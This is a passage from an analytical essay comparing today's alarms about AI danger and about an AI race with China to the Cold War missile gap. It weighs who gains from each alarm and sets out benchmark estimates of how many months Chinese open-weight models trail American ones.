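Fear of blame could explain some of the companies' caution even if they expected to gain nothing from it. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with extra safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Altman has said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, which, if he meant it literally, would require a warning about any such risk, however small. The companies also have reason to fear the courts. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold them liable for harm. Investors can sue too, if a company sells them shares without disclosing a serious risk. But a loud public warning is a doubtful defence, because a company that has called its product dangerous will struggle to argue later that it couldn't foresee the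 damage. Fear of blame therefore explains a cautious release, or a long list of risks in a prospectus, better than it explains Amodei's essays.

### Reasons to play the danger down

A company that is about to sell shares also has reasons to make its products look safe. According to ABC News, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believed its record of preventing the risks he described was the best in the industry. Two weeks earlier Hubinger, the company's head of alignment research, had agreed with Coxon and conceded that the company had no plan yet. Both statements could be true, since the best record in an industry may still be poor. Someone who heard only Amodei's speech would have come away more reassured about Anthropic than Hubinger was.

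In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but a company in this position could exaggerate the danger from AI in general while understating the danger from its own models. A listener who looked only for exaggeration would miss the understatement.

Resident evaluators could catch this kind of understatement, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a meaningful check. If Gyges is right, outsiders might learn of an understatement only when Anthropic allows it.

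## Is the alarm about an AI race with China a new missile gap?

AI companies and American officials also warn that China may overtake the United States in AI. This alarm resembles the missile gap in who stands to gain from it, but it has more basis in fact. The Soviet lead that people feared in 1960 did not exist, whereas Chinese AI models are close behind the best American ones, and anyone can test the released models. The weakest part of the alarm is the claim that losing the lead would do the United States lasting harm.

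### Who compares the two

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread what China can do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has also warned against repeating the error of the bomber and missile gaps. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, told the Senate that he had set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI to use. An officer with that career would more naturally benefit from alarm about a rival's AI, so his warning is more credible. He also told the senators that AI might rival the industrial revolution, so he does think it is important.

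People who are alarmed about the race also use Cold War comparisons. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

### Who gains from the alarm

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within ten years if it did not act. This forecast is hard to test because it runs until 2031 and the United States did act, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If China is still behind in 2031, the commission's members can say that their warning worked.

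Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, points out that he later founded a company to build AI attack drones. He founded it in 2023, so it can't be the reason for what he wrote in 2021, but he now gains if governments believe what he wrote.

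Opponents of regulation use the same warning. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not burden developers with European-style rules. It also quotes the head of a technology trade group, who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulation change their tone when he mentions China.

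The alarm could bring orders to defence contractors, and money and faster purchasing to military leaders. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a January 2026 memo in which the defence secretary takes an "AI arms race" for granted while telling the armed forces how to design their systems. Politicians can use the alarm to present themselves as defenders of the country. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that two prominent Republicans in Congress warned in June that China was eroding the American lead.

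Fear of blame may contribute to the alarm, since a senator who had called the race exaggerated would look foolish if China moved ahead. But the most senior officials don't sound afraid of missing a threat. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with clips in which President Trump says that the United States is leading "by a lot" and his treasury secretary says that China is "trailing substantially". Today's officials mostly say that the United States is ahead and warn against losing that lead, whereas Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead.

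### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker's service. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between the two kinds roughly measures the gap between the countries.

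*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model on a set of standard tests. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

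The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks. Two other estimates cover only hacking. One is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, and the other is in the British AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own figures in the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The lowest figure comes from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

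| Source | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Graylin | Best Chinese models | 2 to 3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| OpenAI, in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast | Best Chinese models | About 6 |
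| Anthropic, in the same podcast | Best Chinese models | 6 to 9 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| The same | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

#### Why the estimates disagree

The size of the lag depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on general ability when its weights came out. In the AI Security Institute's new hacking tests, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about five months earlier.

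Open-weight models also look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. One likely reason is that developers, knowingly or not, train their models on the public test questions.

A small difference in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, which put it five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored two points lower, it would have ranked just below OpenAI's GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both scores.

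Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, because some Chinese companies keep their models closed and some American companies publish theirs. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

#### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap has narrowed on several measures. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. The AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and now puts it at 4 to 7 months.

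Other measures show no such trend. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average gap at three months and now puts it at four. The trend also depends on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's model of December 2024 almost ten months behind, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. China will therefore appear to be catching up if the comparison starts in December, but may appear to be falling back if it starts in January.

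If the trend in Raschka's figures continued in a straight line, Chinese models would catch up with American ones in mid-2028, but on Epoch's figures they never would. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the story that China will certainly catch up spreads because it is simple.

The United States has a much bigger lead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But computing power is a poor guide to how good the models are. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Judging Chinese models by computing power could therefore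 easily underestimate them, unlike the estimates of Soviet bombers from factory floor space, which were too high.

### The two cases side by side

| | Missile gap, around 1960 | AI race, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Soviet Union will soon have far more missiles | China will soon have better AI |
| Headline number | Missiles ready to fire | Months behind |
| Who gains from alarm | The Air Force, missile makers, candidates | AI companies, defence contractors, officials |
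| What is secret | Missile sites, spy flights and official estimates | Unreleased models in both countries |
| Who can check | A few officials | Anyone, for released models |
| The facts | The United States was far ahead | The United States is months ahead |

Satellite photographs eventually showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had. But there is no single right answer to how many months China's AI is behind America's, because it depends on which abilities people choose to test. More evidence will narrow this dispute but not end it.

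Another difference is that outsiders can measure released AI models, while a newspaper reader in 1960 had no way to count Soviet missiles. Raschka could compare released models using public scores, and a British government institute could run its own tests. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. That is true only of unreleased models. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models too, and that the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

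The estimates from interested parties also differ from those in the missile gap. The Air Force gave the highest forecasts of Soviet strength, but the AI companies put China further behind than Graylin or Raschka does. The companies have reason to exaggerate China's strength to alarm legislators, but also to exaggerate their own lead to impress customers and investors.

Anthropic's most alarming figure is hypothetical. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that the lead over China could be about 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation does happen. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But nobody can check how long the lead would have been without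 it, and Anthropic would gain from a crackdown on cheaper rivals. In the same podcast, OpenAI's Sasha Baker said that China's researchers would have very capable models even without distillation.

### Would losing the lead matter?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong word because AI has no finish line. Knowledge also spreads to rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own four months later. A leader that goes faster may just show its rivals sooner what is possible. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. They think this is because those leads depend more on factories and manufacturing skill than on ideas.

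The guests on the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan and David Edelman, doubt that the two countries want the same thing. American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work a person can. China mostly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman thinks that American officials often use the race to justify policies they already wanted, though he finds the idea of a race more deeply rooted in China. China could still pull ahead with weaker models if using AI widely matters most. Graylin notes that China already installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots.

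A lead of a few months also matters little if an army takes years to adopt new technology. According to Graylin, approving a model for secret American military work can take more than a year, and the armed forces reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. That delay is longer than any estimate of China's lag.

#### The case that the danger is real

Chhabra's best argument is about hacking, where a lead of a few months can matter because no one has to build ships or train troops first. A country with the better model could use it to find and repair flaws in its power grid before a rival could use its own model to exploit them.

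*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the broader case that AI can greatly increase a state's power. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, also defends Team B, so the paper's conclusion is no surprise. Members of Congress also worry that China is evading American restrictions. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a House hearing at which the chairman called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat".

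How much a small lead matters depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development, as Amodei says it has begun to do. Suppose an American company is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. By the time a Chinese company reaches the same point, the American one will have made twelve months of progress at the old pace. The lag in release dates is still six months, but the American models are now twice as far ahead. If each improvement brought the next one sooner, the gap could keep growing. Arbel and Tokson expect improvements to get harder instead, which would let the follower catch up. If they are wrong, a small lead today could matter much more than it appears to from the benchmarks.

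Some of the danger doesn't depend on who is ahead. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its maker can't recall it. American companies would not reduce this danger by moving faster, because within a year a downloadable model may be able to do whatever their models can do now.

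If advanced AI is itself dangerous, hurrying to build it also carries a risk that building missiles as a precaution did not. In that case, it is not the harmless insurance that the estimators of the 1950s had in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

### Two alarms with opposite remedies

The leading AI companies warn people about AI, which is a reason to slow down, and about losing to China, which is a reason to speed up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds both warnings in Amodei's September essay and calls this a contradiction. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to decide which country dominates.

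Someone can hold both views if the lead is long enough. A country six months ahead can spend four months on safety and still be two months ahead, but if its lead were only two months, the same delay would leave it two months behind. Chhabra wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, which could lengthen the lead and leave more time for a slowdown. But chip controls would also benefit Anthropic, as an agreed pace at home would, because the controls would hold back its cheaper competitors abroad.

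Other people also have reasons to prefer a particular number. People who want AI companies to slow down, as Vagle seems to, benefit if the American lead looks safe, while opponents of regulation benefit if it looks fragile. Graylin, who wants narrower export controls, cites the small gap as evidence that the present ones aren't working. The test that economists used on stock analysts would work well here. Researchers could compare what a company tells legislators about how close China is with what it tells investors about its own lead.
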